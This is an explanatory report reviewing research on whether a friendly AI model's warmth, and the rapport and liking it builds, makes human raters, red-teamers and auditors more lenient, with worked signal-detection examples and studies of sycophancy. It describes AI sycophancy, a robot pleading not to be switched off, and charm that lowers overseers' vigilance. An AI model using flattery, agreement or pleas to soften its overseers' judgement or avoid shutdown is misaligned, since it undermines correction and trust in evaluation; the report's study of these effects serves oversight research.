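# Rapport and liking as a source of bias in people who rate, test and audit AI

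## What human overseers do and where liking could bias them

AI companies depend on people to judge their models. Some compare a model's answers, and the company uses their choices to train it. Others attack the model to find its faults before the public does. Still others examine the model, or the company's claims about it, and report a verdict. In this report, an *overseer* is anyone whose judgement of an AI system helps to train, test, approve or restrict it.

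Today's chatbots are mostly friendly, and the worry is that an overseer who likes a model, or has grown used to its company, will go easier on it than the evidence warrants. European law already recognises a neighbouring problem. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act expects the people who supervise high-risk systems to stay aware of their own tendency to over-trust what those systems produce, as Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) explain in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*

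There is little direct evidence on how a model's friendliness affects professional red-teamers or auditors. No known experiment has randomly assigned them a warm or a neutral version of the same model. The existing evidence comes from members of the public, crowdworkers, and other professionals whose job is to judge people, and it may or may not apply to red-teamers and auditors.

### Three jobs

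A rater reads a question and two answers, marks the better answer, and goes on to the next pair. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the method, gives a pair from PRISM, a collection of people's feedback on answers from several models. Someone asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", who had left office in 2018. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change, so the user should check a recent source. The person preferred the second answer.

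One such choice matters little, but developers collect tens of thousands. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, used such choices to train its older model GPT-3. OpenAI hired 40 contractors to rank the model's outputs, then used the rankings to train a second model, a *preference model* (called a reward model in the paper), to predict which output the contractors would prefer. GPT-3 then wrote answers, the preference model scored them, and the training algorithm adjusted GPT-3 to make high-scoring answers more likely. The contractors preferred the outputs of a small model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

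Raters' tastes affect training through the preference model, which assigns each answer a score *r*. In the usual version, the predicted chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), so only the gap between the two scores matters. Suppose raters pick the friendlier of two equally accurate answers 60% of the time. The gap that fits their choices is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 in favour of the friendlier answer, and training then pushes the AI towards friendliness. (There is also evidence, discussed later, that ratings reward agreement with the user.) Preferring friendly answers isn't a mistake in itself, since a company may well want a pleasant product. It becomes a problem when raters choose a faulty answer because it is friendly, since the record of their choices doesn't show their reasons.

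A red-teamer tries to make the model fail. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, once told several hundred untrained crowdworkers to "make the AI behave badly", according to *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024). The workers chatted with a model, tried to get harmful replies from it, and then judged how harmful those replies were. Because they graded the model right after talking with it, rapport had ample opportunity to bias their judgments. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reviewed six exercises and found that hand-picked experts usually had fewer limits on time than crowdworkers did, and sometimes got a version of the model without its safeguards.

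An auditor works further from the conversation. In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). The review assessed whether Anthropic's own report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, which METR received unredacted, gave adequate information and whether its analysis was rigorous. Because METR was judging a document, the model's manner could influence it less directly. But auditors also test models, and their findings matter. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, it cited METR's testing as consistent with its own view that the model posed a low risk in automating AI research.

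### Warmth, liking, rapport, attachment, sycophancy

Warmth and sycophancy are easy to confuse. In an invented example, a red-teamer tells a model that a fund which fell 50% and then rose 50% is back where it started, and asks the model to confirm this. The fund is actually down 25%. The model might reply, "Good on you for checking! Nearly everyone trips over this one. You'd still be down a quarter," which is warm and corrects the error. Or it might reply, "Correct. The fund has broken even," which is sycophantic but not warm.

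*Warmth* is the friendliness and good intent that a model's manner conveys, whatever its answers contain. *Sycophancy* is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or useful criticism. A model can show one without the other, as in the fund example, but the two tend to occur together. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) tested models on questions with checkable answers before and after warmth training, and found that the training raised the chance of a wrong answer by 7.43 percentage points on average.

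Warmth is also separate from competence, so people can find a model kind but not very bright. Social psychologists often treat these as the two dimensions on which people form stereotypes of others, and Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) apply this scheme to chatbots in *The Decision to Verify*.

*Liking* is a feeling the person has. The red-teamer may notice that the first reply is friendly but find it cloying, in which case there is warmth without liking. Psychologists also call liking "interpersonal attraction", which can mislead a newcomer because the term covers what people feel for a good colleague or a pleasant neighbour as well as for a lover, and the bias in question doesn't require romance.

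*Rapport* is a sense of ease and mutual understanding that builds up during an exchange. If the model works the unlucky fund into a joke forty minutes later and the red-teamer laughs, that is rapport. A rater who sees two isolated answers can like one of them but has hardly any chance to build rapport. *Parasocial attachment* is a bond that outlasts the session and that the other party does not return in the ordinary way, like a viewer's bond with a television presenter. A red-teamer who looks forward to the next shift with this model, and feels a small loss when the company retires it, has some parasocial attachment to it.

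Adding kind phrases to a chatbot changes its warmth, but experimenters still have to measure whether people like it. They can't learn much about attachment from a ten-minute session.

### Where leniency could enter

In another invented case, a red-teamer wants to know whether a model will help a man find an ex-partner who moved away to escape him.

Testers have to think of a harm before they can test for it, and no team can look for everything. Feffer and colleagues report that crowdworkers on a time limit tended to stay with the kinds of harm that were easy to produce, so harder ones could go untested. Gillespie and colleagues add that early red teams had to invent their own lists of harms as they worked. Liking could also narrow the search, because a tester who thinks of the model as kind might never think to test it with requests about stalking.

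Then comes persistence. The model declines gently, remarks on how painful the separation must be, and offers to talk about it. A fifth attempt with a cover story about a lost cousin might get through. But pressing on means lying to something that has just been nice, and some testers may stop at two. (Red-teamers' own accounts of the work come later.)

Suppose a user persists with a request and the model explains how to search public property records by name. An evaluator may be unsure whether the answer is civic information or help for a stalker. People often settle such doubts in a model's favour. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that fluent, well-structured answers led human evaluators to fill in gaps, resolve contradictions and treat speculative claims as reasonable elaborations. Fluency caused the effect in that study, but evaluators might give a model they like the same benefit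 of the doubt, assuming good intentions as well as supplying missing logic.

The tester then rates how harmful the answer is. On a five-point scale it could get a 2 or a 4, depending a good deal on who is judging. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) describes earlier work in which red-teamers from the group targeted by a stereotype rated the same conversation as more harmful than outsiders did. If group membership can affect a score, the tester's feelings about the model plausibly can too.

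Last, the tester decides what to report. They can present the property-records answer as a serious finding, put it in a footnote, or leave it out. Feffer and colleagues found no common standard for disclosing red-team results, and only half of the exercises they reviewed had made specific examples of harmful behaviour public.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework from researchers in several disciplines, divides oversight along similar lines. Cues of a problem have to be available, and the overseer has to notice them, interpret them correctly, and be able and willing to intervene. In this framework, availability depends mostly on things like logs, alerts and timing. Red-teaming is unusual because the overseer produces the cues. If a tester gives up after two polite refusals, there is no bad transcript, and even a strict second reader can't spot the problems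 that further attempts might have revealed.

### Leniency and sensitivity

*Leniency* means requiring more evidence of a fault before reporting it, or scoring the same fault as less serious. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, separates leniency from failing to see the fault. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who oversee AI.

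Heeger's lecture notes, *Signal Detection Theory*, explain the idea with two doctors who look for tumours in the same scan. The doctors are equally well trained and get the same information from it. One orders a biopsy at the slightest doubt, because a missed tumour can kill, while the other wants stronger evidence first, to spare patients needless surgery.

In an invented example, a judge reads 100 transcripts of conversations with a model, 50 harmful and 50 harmless, and forms an impression of how harmful each one is, represented here by a single number. These impressions are noisy. For harmless transcripts they follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and for harmful ones a bell curve with mean 1.5 and the same standard deviation. *Sensitivity*, written d′, is the distance between the two means in standard deviations, which here is 1.5. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective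 Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) uses the same definition for people who work with automated aids. Because the curves overlap, no threshold for calling a transcript harmful classifies every transcript correctly.

The judge reports every transcript whose number exceeds a threshold, initially set at 0.75, midway between the means. The judge misses a harmful transcript when its number falls more than 0.75 below the mean for harmful transcripts, which happens about 23% of the time. By symmetry, the judge also reports about 23% of the harmless ones. Then the judge comes to like the model, wants a little more evidence before reporting, and raises the threshold to 1.25. Misses rise to about 40%, and false alarms fall to about 11%. Of the 50 harmful transcripts, the judge now misses about 20, up from about 11.

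Overall accuracy falls only from 77% to 75%, while the number of harmful transcripts getting through nearly doubles. A manager who tracked only accuracy would see little sign of that increase.

Suppose instead that a judge is inattentive, and boredom or fatigue cuts d′ to 0.5. If the judge keeps the threshold midway between the means, now at 0.25, this judge also misses 20 harmful transcripts but reports 20 harmless ones as well.

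| Judge | Harmful transcripts missed (of 50) | Harmless transcripts reported (of 50) | Accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 11 | 11 | 77% | 1.5 |
| Lenient | 20 | 5 | 75% | 1.5 |
| Inattentive | 20 | 20 | 60% | 0.5 |

The number of misses alone doesn't distinguish the lenient judge from the inattentive one. The lenient judge can still tell good transcripts from bad but needs to flag them on weaker evidence, while the inattentive judge needs rest, training or fewer transcripts.

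Liking could do both kinds of damage, since someone who is enjoying a conversation may also read it less closely. But a human overseer who distrusts charm might instead become too suspicious of a warm model. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found a similar reaction, though its overseers were five AI models rather than people. It planted errors in restaurant recommendations and varied how thoroughly the recommending assistant described its own checking. The models still caught nearly every error, but they rejected more correct recommendations as the descriptions became more elaborate. In the most susceptible model, the false alarm rate rose from 58% to 96%.

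### What a convincing test needs

To measure this bias, the experimenter has to know where the faults are, because overseers who report few faults in a warm model may be right. If warmth training adds errors, as it did in the study above, overseers who complain equally often about a warm model and a plain one would be treating the warm one more leniently. The cleanest design keeps the faulty content identical and changes only the model's manner.

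The test also needs items without faults. Heeger describes a commission that reviewed 10,000 medical cases in Boston and found 100 that doctors had handled very badly, only 20 of which led to a lawsuit. Ralph Nader and others concluded that patients sue too rarely, but nobody can conclude that without knowing how many of the other 9,900 cases led to a lawsuit.

Chance must decide who meets the warm version, because people who choose to spend long hours with a model probably liked it already.

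A test for bias from liking has to measure the errors people catch as well as what they approve of. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) gave each of 800 crowdworkers one AI-written explanation of a moral judgement, often with a planted error, in a hedged, neutral or confident tone. Confidence and warmth are different, but both are matters of manner. When the tone was confident, 40.5% of people flagged an error, compared with 47.0% when it was neutral. Agreement with the verdict and stated trust barely changed, so a survey of approval would have missed the effect. However, the two percentages appear to pool flawed explanations with clean ones, so on their own they can't show whether confidence made people less willing to report an error or less able to spot one.

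Langer and colleagues, writing about the AI Act, would like regulators to consider tests of this general kind. A checklist can confirm that someone has warned an overseer about over-trust, but it takes an experiment to find out whether the overseer catches bad outputs. The researchers concede that such experiments are expensive and may not transfer from one setting to another.

An experiment that gives red-teamers the same finished transcripts can only detect leniency in reading, scoring and reporting. To learn whether red-teamers stop probing a warm model too soon, researchers would have to plant a fault in a live model and count how many find it.

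Yazan and colleagues came fairly close to the simpler design with members of the public. They randomly assigned 199 people to a warm or a neutral chatbot that answered six factual questions, three of them wrongly, and recorded whether each person ended up agreeing with it. The warm chatbot scored 5.66 on their warmth scale. The neutral one still scored 4.78, which the researchers took as a sign that people find chatbots warm by default, so the study was closer to a comparison between a friendly chatbot and a friendlier one.

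## Experiments on whether people forgive more errors from a friendly machine

Psychologists were already testing whether people go easy on machines in the 1990s. Clifford Nass and his colleagues started from the observation that students give kinder answers about a lesson when their teacher asks than when a stranger asks on her behalf. In *Are people polite to computers?*, Nass, Moon and Carney (1999) tested whether people extend the same courtesy to a computer.

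In Heyselaar (2023), *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, a desktop computer showed each student 20 facts about American culture, such as the share of teenagers who kiss on a first date, and then gave a 12-question test. It then showed every student a score of eight, regardless of their answers, along with praise for its own teaching. Students rated how well words such as "competent", "fair" and "warm" described the session. Each student entered the ratings on the same computer, on an identical one in another room, or on paper.

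People who stayed at the same computer gave higher ratings than either of the other groups. Their ratings also varied less, which the researchers took as a sign of white lies. Only 30 people took part, but a repeat with 30 more people and a computer that spoke had the same results.

The text-based computer called itself "this computer", never "I", and used no emotional language, so the experiment measured courtesy rather than a response to warmth. The courtesy was also limited, since students who walked to another room gave the same lesson lower marks. If overseers were lenient only in this way, a company could fix the problem by having them submit their verdicts somewhere else.

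Nass and his colleague Byron Reeves drew a much broader conclusion, the theory that *Computers Are Social Actors* (CASA). They argued that human brains evolved in a world where only living things, and mostly other people, behaved socially, so people respond to social cues automatically, even when the cues come from a machine they know has no feelings. Heyselaar quotes Reeves and Nass as claiming that this holds for every group they tested, whatever people's age or knowledge. If they were right, knowing how a language model works would not protect a red-teamer from responding this way.

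In *Silicon sycophants* (1997), Fogg and Nass had 41 people do a cooperative task with a computer that gave them one of three kinds of feedback. People responded to flattery as positively as to praise they took to be sincere. In *How Users Reciprocate to Computers* (1997), Fogg and Nass found that people gave more help to a computer that had helped them earlier than to a different computer. They also worked longer, did the work better and felt happier. A tester who uses a model for their own coding in the morning and attacks it in the afternoon might feel slightly indebted to it. But the experiment also found signs of retaliation, so people's social responses to a machine aren't always kind.

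Switching a machine off is closer to what overseers do when they restrict a model. Horstmann and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants...*, had 85 people interact with a robot and then gave them the chance to turn it off. The robot had been sociable with some people and businesslike with others. For some it also objected to being switched off, and people left it on more often when it did. Earlier friendliness doesn't seem to explain their reluctance, because people hesitated longest when a businesslike robot suddenly objected, as The Register reported in *Uptight robots that suddenly beg to stay alive* (2018). The researchers suspected that the emotional plea clashed with the impression the robot had made. Participants could also leave the robot on without a reason, whereas an overseer who has found a dangerous fault has a reason to act.

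### Whether the effect survives familiarity

In 2022 Heyselaar repeated the politeness experiment with 132 people at Radboud University in the Netherlands, leaving out the paper questionnaire. In the original, students who used the same computer rated it 5.6 out of 10 on average, and those who went to the other room rated it 4.5. In the repeat, both groups averaged 5.7, and the spread of ratings no longer differed between them.

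The original effect was suspiciously large, at about 1.6 standard deviations. That is a very large difference to get from having people walk to the next room, and an experiment with ten people per group can reliably detect only very large effects. A rough 95% interval around the repeat's result runs from −0.37 to 0.31 standard deviations, so some politeness is still possible, but far less than the first experiment found.

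Heyselaar attributes the politeness of the 1990s students to novelty. They had hardly ever met a computer that behaved socially, and people tend to rate new technology kindly until they get used to it. Heyselaar cites a three-week study in which people's ratings of a chatbot "friend" for intimacy and likability fell with each conversation. If novelty fully explains the effect, overseers who spend all day with models should be among the people least influenced by a model's friendliness.

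Heyselaar concedes that there is a more mundane explanation. People now assume that computers share data, so the participants may have been polite in both rooms. Both new averages are closer to the old polite group's 5.6 than to 4.5, although comparing raw scores across three decades and two countries is weak evidence.

Shechtman and Horowitz's earlier paper, *Media Inequality in Conversation*, used an experiment on text conversations to challenge the theory that people treat computers and humans alike. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found that people tried harder to defer to, engage or appease an interviewer they took for a human than one they took for a computer.

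Unlike Heyselaar's desktop computer, modern chatbots hold a conversation. *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions* repeated a 2019 study of chatbots that write in a conversational, human style. The style still increased *social presence*, the sense that someone is there, but the replication confirmed only some of the original findings, and the effects were generally smaller. This is roughly what Heyselaar's argument predicts for a new technology that is becoming ordinary.

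Two studies differ on how much it matters whether people know they are dealing with a machine, as overseers do. Folk, Yu and Dunn asked 801 people to share good news with a supportive or less supportive partner that they believed was either a chatbot or a human. How people felt afterwards depended on the partner's style, not on whether they thought it was human. But Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, found that the label mattered a lot. Their 492 participants completed a text version of a procedure for quickly building closeness between strangers. In the more emotional conversations, an AI created more closeness than human partners did, apparently because it disclosed more about itself, but only when the researchers had labelled it human.

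Feeling good after some encouragement is a smaller effect than feeling close to someone, so both results could be right. Together they suggest that a model can easily improve an overseer's mood, but that deeper rapport is harder to build when the overseer knows they are talking to a model.

### A warm chatbot with planted errors

None of these experiments included errors for people to forgive. But Yazan and colleagues planted three errors for each participant in their study of warm and neutral chatbots, described earlier.

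The researchers chose questions on which web sources conflict, so that a wrong answer would look plausible. One asked which single man-eating animal is responsible for the most deaths. The right answer is the Champawat tigress, which lived in Nepal and northern India in the late 19th century. The chatbot's wrong answer was the Anopheles mosquito, which kills people by spreading disease and doesn't eat them. Each question had four options, and every participant saw the chatbot's answer before choosing. Participants could also send the chatbot messages, search the web or ask another AI. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

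The researchers had the chatbot rewrite its neutral answers to make them warm. Each warm answer opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and emotional words, and ended with an offer to explore the topic further. The factual claims, right or wrong, stayed the same, so the warm answers had none of the extra errors that training a chatbot to be warm can add.

The researchers estimated the effect of warmth in *log-odds*, the logarithm of the odds. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Adding 0.72 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by e^0.72, or about 2. The intervals below are calculated from the paper's standard errors.

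| Outcome | Effect of warmth (log-odds) | Odds ratio (95% interval) | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing when the chatbot was wrong | 0.72 | 2.05 (1.08 to 3.92) | .030 |
| Agreeing when the chatbot was right | 0.66 | 1.93 (0.97 to 3.84) | .057 |
| Agreeing, all questions | 0.47 | 1.60 (0.94 to 2.72) | .077 |
| Choosing correctly when the chatbot was wrong | −0.29 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.35) | .347 |
| Choosing correctly, all questions | 0.18 | 1.20 (0.89 to 1.61) | .225 |

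An odds ratio of 2 means that the odds of agreeing doubled, so the share of people who agreed less than doubled. Someone with a 40% chance of accepting a wrong answer from the neutral chatbot would have about a 57% chance of accepting it from the warm one. For someone with a 10% chance, it would rise to about 18%.

People agreed with more wrong answers from the warm chatbot, yet they didn't clearly get more questions wrong. This is partly because each question had four options. Suppose 100 people face a question that the chatbot has answered wrongly. The numbers for the neutral chatbot are invented, and the numbers for the warm one are calculated from them using the study's estimates.

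| | Accept the chatbot's wrong answer | Choose the right answer | Choose another wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 40 | 35 | 25 |
| Warm chatbot | 58 | 29 | 13 |

Eighteen more people follow the warm chatbot, but 12 of them would have been wrong anyway. Only six give up a right answer, and a change that small is easy to miss in a study of this size.

For oversight, agreement with the chatbot is a more useful measure than the number of correct answers, because a rater can catch an error without knowing the right answer. Someone who rejects the chatbot's answer of mosquito has caught its error, even if they then pick another wrong animal instead of the tigress.

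The accuracy estimate is also very imprecise. Its interval is consistent with the odds of a right answer falling by more than half or rising by a third, so the study doesn't show whether warmth affects accuracy.

### How much weight one p-value can bear

The finding on agreement is fragile too. A p-value of .030 means that if warmth had no effect, a result at least this far from zero would turn up about 3% of the time. But even if the true effect were exactly as large as the estimate, a new experiment of the same size would reach p < .05 only about 58% of the time.

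Yazan and colleagues also tested for an effect of warmth in at least eight statistical models, covering agreement, accuracy and checking, and found one p-value below .05. If warmth had no effect and eight tests were independent, the chance of at least one such result would be about a third. These tests overlap, so that figure is only a guide. But a standard correction for the three agreement tests alone would require a p-value below about .017.

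It's also a bit worrying that the estimate shrank and the p-value rose to .077 when the researchers combined all the questions, because twice as much data should normally make a real effect easier to see.

Another problem is that the statistical models adjust for how much each person trusts chatbots and how hard the person thought each question was for the chatbot. The researchers measured both after participants had met the warm or neutral version, so warmth could have changed those answers. Adjusting for something that warmth has changed can push the estimate up or down.

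Still, the hypothesis that warmth would increase agreement was made in advance, and all three estimates of agreement are in the same direction. Warmth probably made people somewhat more willing to accept what the chatbot told them, though the size of the effect is very uncertain.

The researchers stress that warmth increased agreement with *wrong* answers, because only that result was significant at the .05 level. But the estimate for right answers is nearly the same (0.66, against 0.72 for wrong answers), and the data give no reason to think the two differ. If the effect is real, then in signal detection terms warmth seems to have made people more lenient rather than less able to tell right answers from wrong ones. That leniency might even benefit an ordinary user with a mostly accurate chatbot, but not an overseer, whose job is to catch the bad answers.

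Warmth had no detectable effect on checking, which was mostly a matter of habit. Of the 199 participants, 82 looked at ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 did so for none. But the estimate is very imprecise, and warmth could have cut the odds of visiting such a site to a tenth or tripled them. The experiment therefore provides almost no evidence about the concern in red-teaming, which is that testers will stop probing too soon.

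Afterwards the researchers asked everyone how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot. Only seven people mentioned its warmth. Four counted it against the chatbot, including one who said the chatbot was often wrong despite being so cheerful, and three counted it in the chatbot's favour. Yazan and colleagues infer that warmth influenced people without their noticing. That may be right, but people would also have failed to mention warmth if it had no effect on them.

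The experiment involved very little rapport. Almost 60% of participants never messaged the chatbot, so they experienced its warmth only by reading six cheerful paragraphs. Their task was fairly similar to a rater's job, but it had little in common with a red-teamer's.

### Sounding kind and sounding capable

An earlier experiment found a much weaker effect on behaviour. In *REL-A.I.* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), 50 people played a trivia game with AI agents. Players saw a question, such as what the capital of Estonia is, and the beginning of the agent's reply, like "I'm certain it's...", but not the answer. If they relied on the agent, they gained points when it was right and lost points when it was wrong. They could instead say they would look the answer up later, for no points.

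Two of the agents were identical except that one began half of its replies with a greeting. The greetings raised its perceived warmth by 33% on average, its perceived competence by 8% and reliance on it by 1.7%. "I'm happy to help!" raised perceived warmth the most, by 49%, and raised reliance by 2.9%. "I'm here to help" raised perceived warmth by a quarter but barely changed reliance.

Players relied more on agents they perceived as competent. When the researchers grouped players by how the greetings had changed their impressions, reliance differed by 30% depending on perceived competence. Perceived warmth and human-likeness were also closely associated with reliance, but competence was the dominant predictor when the researchers put all three into one regression. However, the researchers did not randomly assign perceived competence, so players who were already inclined to rely on an agent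 may have rated it as more competent for that reason.

People often see a nicer person as slightly less able. Zhou and colleagues found no such trade-off with their agents, and if anything the friendlier agent seemed slightly more capable. Warmth might therefore affect overseers mainly indirectly, by making a model look more competent than it is.

The game differs considerably from oversight. Players never saw an answer, so they couldn't catch an error, and their points didn't affect their pay. A greeting is also a weaker display of friendliness than the emojis and enthusiasm that Yazan and colleagues used. But the result is a good reason not to treat ratings of warmth as a measure of behaviour, since a model's manner can change people's ratings of it by a third while barely changing what they do.

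### When charm backfires

Some experiments found the opposite of what people who worry about friendly models would expect. Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn't Try to Be Your Friend* (2025) describes four such experiments by Sidney Scott-Sharoni, who had expected people to listen to agents they liked.

In one experiment, people answered trivia questions, saw an AI's response, and could then change their answers. The more human-like they found the agent, the less often they did so. In another, a voice agent gave its opinion on moral choices, such as what to do when a restaurant undercharges you. People liked the human-like version better but followed the robotic one more. In a driving simulation, participants didn't consistently obey either kind of agent, though the human-like one was again less effective.

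The remaining experiment comes closest to testing forgiveness. People played a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player can cooperate or betray the other, against a human-like or a robotic agent. Those who played the human-like agent became less cooperative over time, while those who played the robotic one cooperated at a steady rate. Scott-Sharoni had predicted that people would retaliate when a human-like agent failed to cooperate. People may hold a human-like machine to human standards and resent it when it falls short.

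Scott-Sharoni attributes the pattern to *automation bias*, the tendency to see machines as more objective than people. A human-like agent loses some of that advantage. If this is right, a flat, mechanical manner isn't a neutral baseline for testing, because it can lead testers to give a model undeserved credit.

The university's announcement gives no sample sizes or effect sizes, so it's hard to say how strong this evidence is. Human-likeness also isn't the same as warmth, since a surly agent can sound very human. And someone who ignores an agent's advice hasn't necessarily judged it harshly. But the experiments show that people can like an agent and still not do what it says.

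*Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2026) separated praise from agreement, which ordinary flattery combines. In the experiment, 224 people discussed self-driving cars with a chatbot that either praised them, with phrases like "That's an excellent point!", or kept a neutral tone. Independently of tone, the chatbot either took the user's side after learning what it was or continued to give both sides. Participants then rated how authentic the chatbot seemed on a seven-point scale.

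| Chatbot's manner | Took the user's side | Kept giving both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Praised the user | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Agreement looked fake when it came with praise and sincere when the tone was neutral. The differences are about half a point or less, and the p-value for the pattern is .033, so this result deserves the same caution as the one from Yazan and colleagues.

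The evidence on trust is less direct. Sun and Wang estimate that praise combined with agreement reduced trust by making the chatbot seem less authentic. However, participants rated authenticity and trust in the same questionnaire, and people who disliked the chatbot may have marked it down on both. But praise also made participants feel more strongly that someone was there, which was associated with more trust. So the study shows that praise can make a chatbot that agrees with everything seem less authentic, but not that praise is harmless.

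Sun and Wang explain this with *persuasion knowledge*, which is what people know about the ways others try to influence them. A shopper who knows that a sales assistant works on commission, for example, will discount the compliment that a jacket was made for them. People may not think much about one friendly signal, but when a chatbot both praises them and agrees with them, they start to wonder why. Twenty-six participants who got both expressed this scepticism, and one compared the chatbot to a "yes man" whom nobody takes seriously. By contrast, a participant whose chatbot agreed without praising him didn't attribute the agreement to its programming, because he thought he was making good points.

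Red-teamers ought to have plenty of persuasion knowledge, because spotting manipulation is part of their job. That might protect them from obvious flattery, but it may help less against a model that agrees with them in a sober, professional tone.

Charm could also backfire through *reactance*, the urge to push back when someone seems to be limiting your freedom to think or act. A chatbot that gushes might feel pushy. Sun and Wang measured reactance by asking people how irritated or angry they felt and whether they had argued against the chatbot in their heads. Praise had no clear effect on reactance, so persuasion knowledge explains their results better. Reactance was lower when the chatbot took the user's side (2.09 on average) than when it kept giving both sides (2.75, p = .004).

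This may be the study's most relevant number for oversight, because one question on the scale asked whether people had found themselves looking for flaws in how the chatbot presented its information, which is part of an overseer's job. The scale also includes several questions about annoyance, so the number can't show that people looked for flaws less. But it suggests that agreement reduces people's vigilance more than friendliness does.

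### Forgiving an error that someone has noticed

Forgiveness here can mean accepting a wrong answer without realising it is wrong, as in the quiz with the tigress, or seeing the error and excusing it. The second is closer to what happens when a red-teamer finds a bad answer and scores it as minor.

There is less evidence on whether people excuse errors. In a review of earlier work, Yazan and colleagues report that Cao and colleagues (2024) found people more forgiving of a chatbot's errors when it seemed highly human-like. This is the most direct support for the worry about leniency, but it concerns human-likeness rather than friendliness, and the participants were not overseers. An overseer who forgives an error leaves it in the product for everyone else, whereas a user who does so may only intend to keep using the product.

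Yazan and colleagues also cite Xiao and colleagues (2024), who found that warmth made people see less risk in chatbots but didn't make them more accepting of them. This could be the worse combination for an overseer, since someone with no particular wish to use a model might still rate its faults as less dangerous.

Yazan and colleagues also report that Takayanagi and colleagues (2025) found people trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more, even though its guidance was objectively worse. It isn't clear whether those people excused the poor advice or never noticed it. The second seems more likely, because bad financial advice is hard to spot when you get it.

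Not every experiment finds an effect. In a student thesis at Leiden University, Oleksa had people make a series of judgement calls with advice from a text chatbot, and varied whether the chatbot used warm, companionable cues. Overall, the cues made no difference to how often people followed the advice. They did seem to matter for people with little confidence in their own judgement, but this result came from an exploratory analysis, and such results often fail to be confirmed by later studies.

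It would make sense if this result held up, because people who are guessing have more reason to rely on a chatbot's manner than people who know the answer. Overseers often have to guess, since they may be judging a long proof or a large body of code that they could not have written themselves. A model's manner could influence their verdict more in those cases than when any rater can see the error.

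## What raters reward, and how training magnifies it

Because companies train their models on raters' choices, it matters which answers people rate highly, as well as which ones they believe.

Most experiments on this question vary whether the AI agrees with people. Agreement tends to sound friendly, and some of the experiments also changed the AI's manner, so they mostly can't separate liking for a warm model from the pleasure of being told you're right.

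### Taking the user's side

In one experiment in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 804 people imagined that they had written one of four posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had decided that each poster was in the wrong, but GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, had sided with the poster. Participants read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In another experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o that treated their actions as either justified or unjustified.

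In Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same title, people rated the supportive replies about 9% higher in quality in both experiments and were 13% more willing to use the model again. The published version added a third experiment, bringing the total to 2,405 people and the range for quality to 9% to 15%. The experiments had no neutral condition, because readers tended to take neutral replies as approval. Without one, the gap could come from people marking down criticism as much as from marking up flattery.

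In the added experiment, some people were told that a human had written the reply and others that an AI had. People gave the same text lower marks when they thought an AI had written it, but the text changed their view of the dispute just as much. Overseers always know they are judging an AI, and this result suggests that knowing this might make them stricter in general without making them less swayed by an AI that agrees with them.

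Cheng and colleagues also came closer than most to separating warmth from agreement. For the imagined conflicts, they had GPT-4o rewrite each reply in the tone of a close friend, with phrases like "Hey there" and "I'm here for you", while keeping the content the same. After correction for the number of tests, the friendly tone had no overall effect on perceived quality, trust or willingness to return. Agreement raised the model's perceived integrity less when the reply was also friendly, which fits Sun and Wang's finding that praise and agreement together can seem fake.

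This is some evidence that raters reward agreement more than warmth. But the margin of error for the effect of agreement on quality was about a third of a point on a seven-point scale, so the study could easily have missed a small effect of tone. Each person also read only one reply, which is hardly enough to build rapport.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, had 500 people each describe a personal problem and talk briefly with three systems, labelled A, B and C. One supported their view, one stayed impartial and one challenged them. When asked which system they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the supportive one, compared with the 33% expected by chance.

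People who chose the supportive system were especially likely to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say their choice gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging system more often said its advice was the most objective.

All three systems had the same instructions on tone, so only agreement should have varied. But the researchers used a second AI call to remove validating language from the neutral system's responses, which probably removed some warmth too.

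In a related experiment, 391 people rated either the supportive or the neutral system. They gave the supportive one higher marks for emotional support and for recognising their strengths, but about the same marks for practical advice and new perspectives. This suggests that people can enjoy a flattering model without thinking its information is better. But a rater who records only an overall preference cannot express that distinction.

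The researchers also ran a three-week study with 1,364 people, some of whom used no AI. Participants felt increasingly understood by both the supportive and the neutral system, and the feeling grew faster with the supportive one, even though neither system remembered earlier conversations. At least one of the systems' social effects therefore grew with familiarity, whereas Heyselaar's novelty argument would predict that such effects fade. This matters for overseers who work with the same model for weeks.

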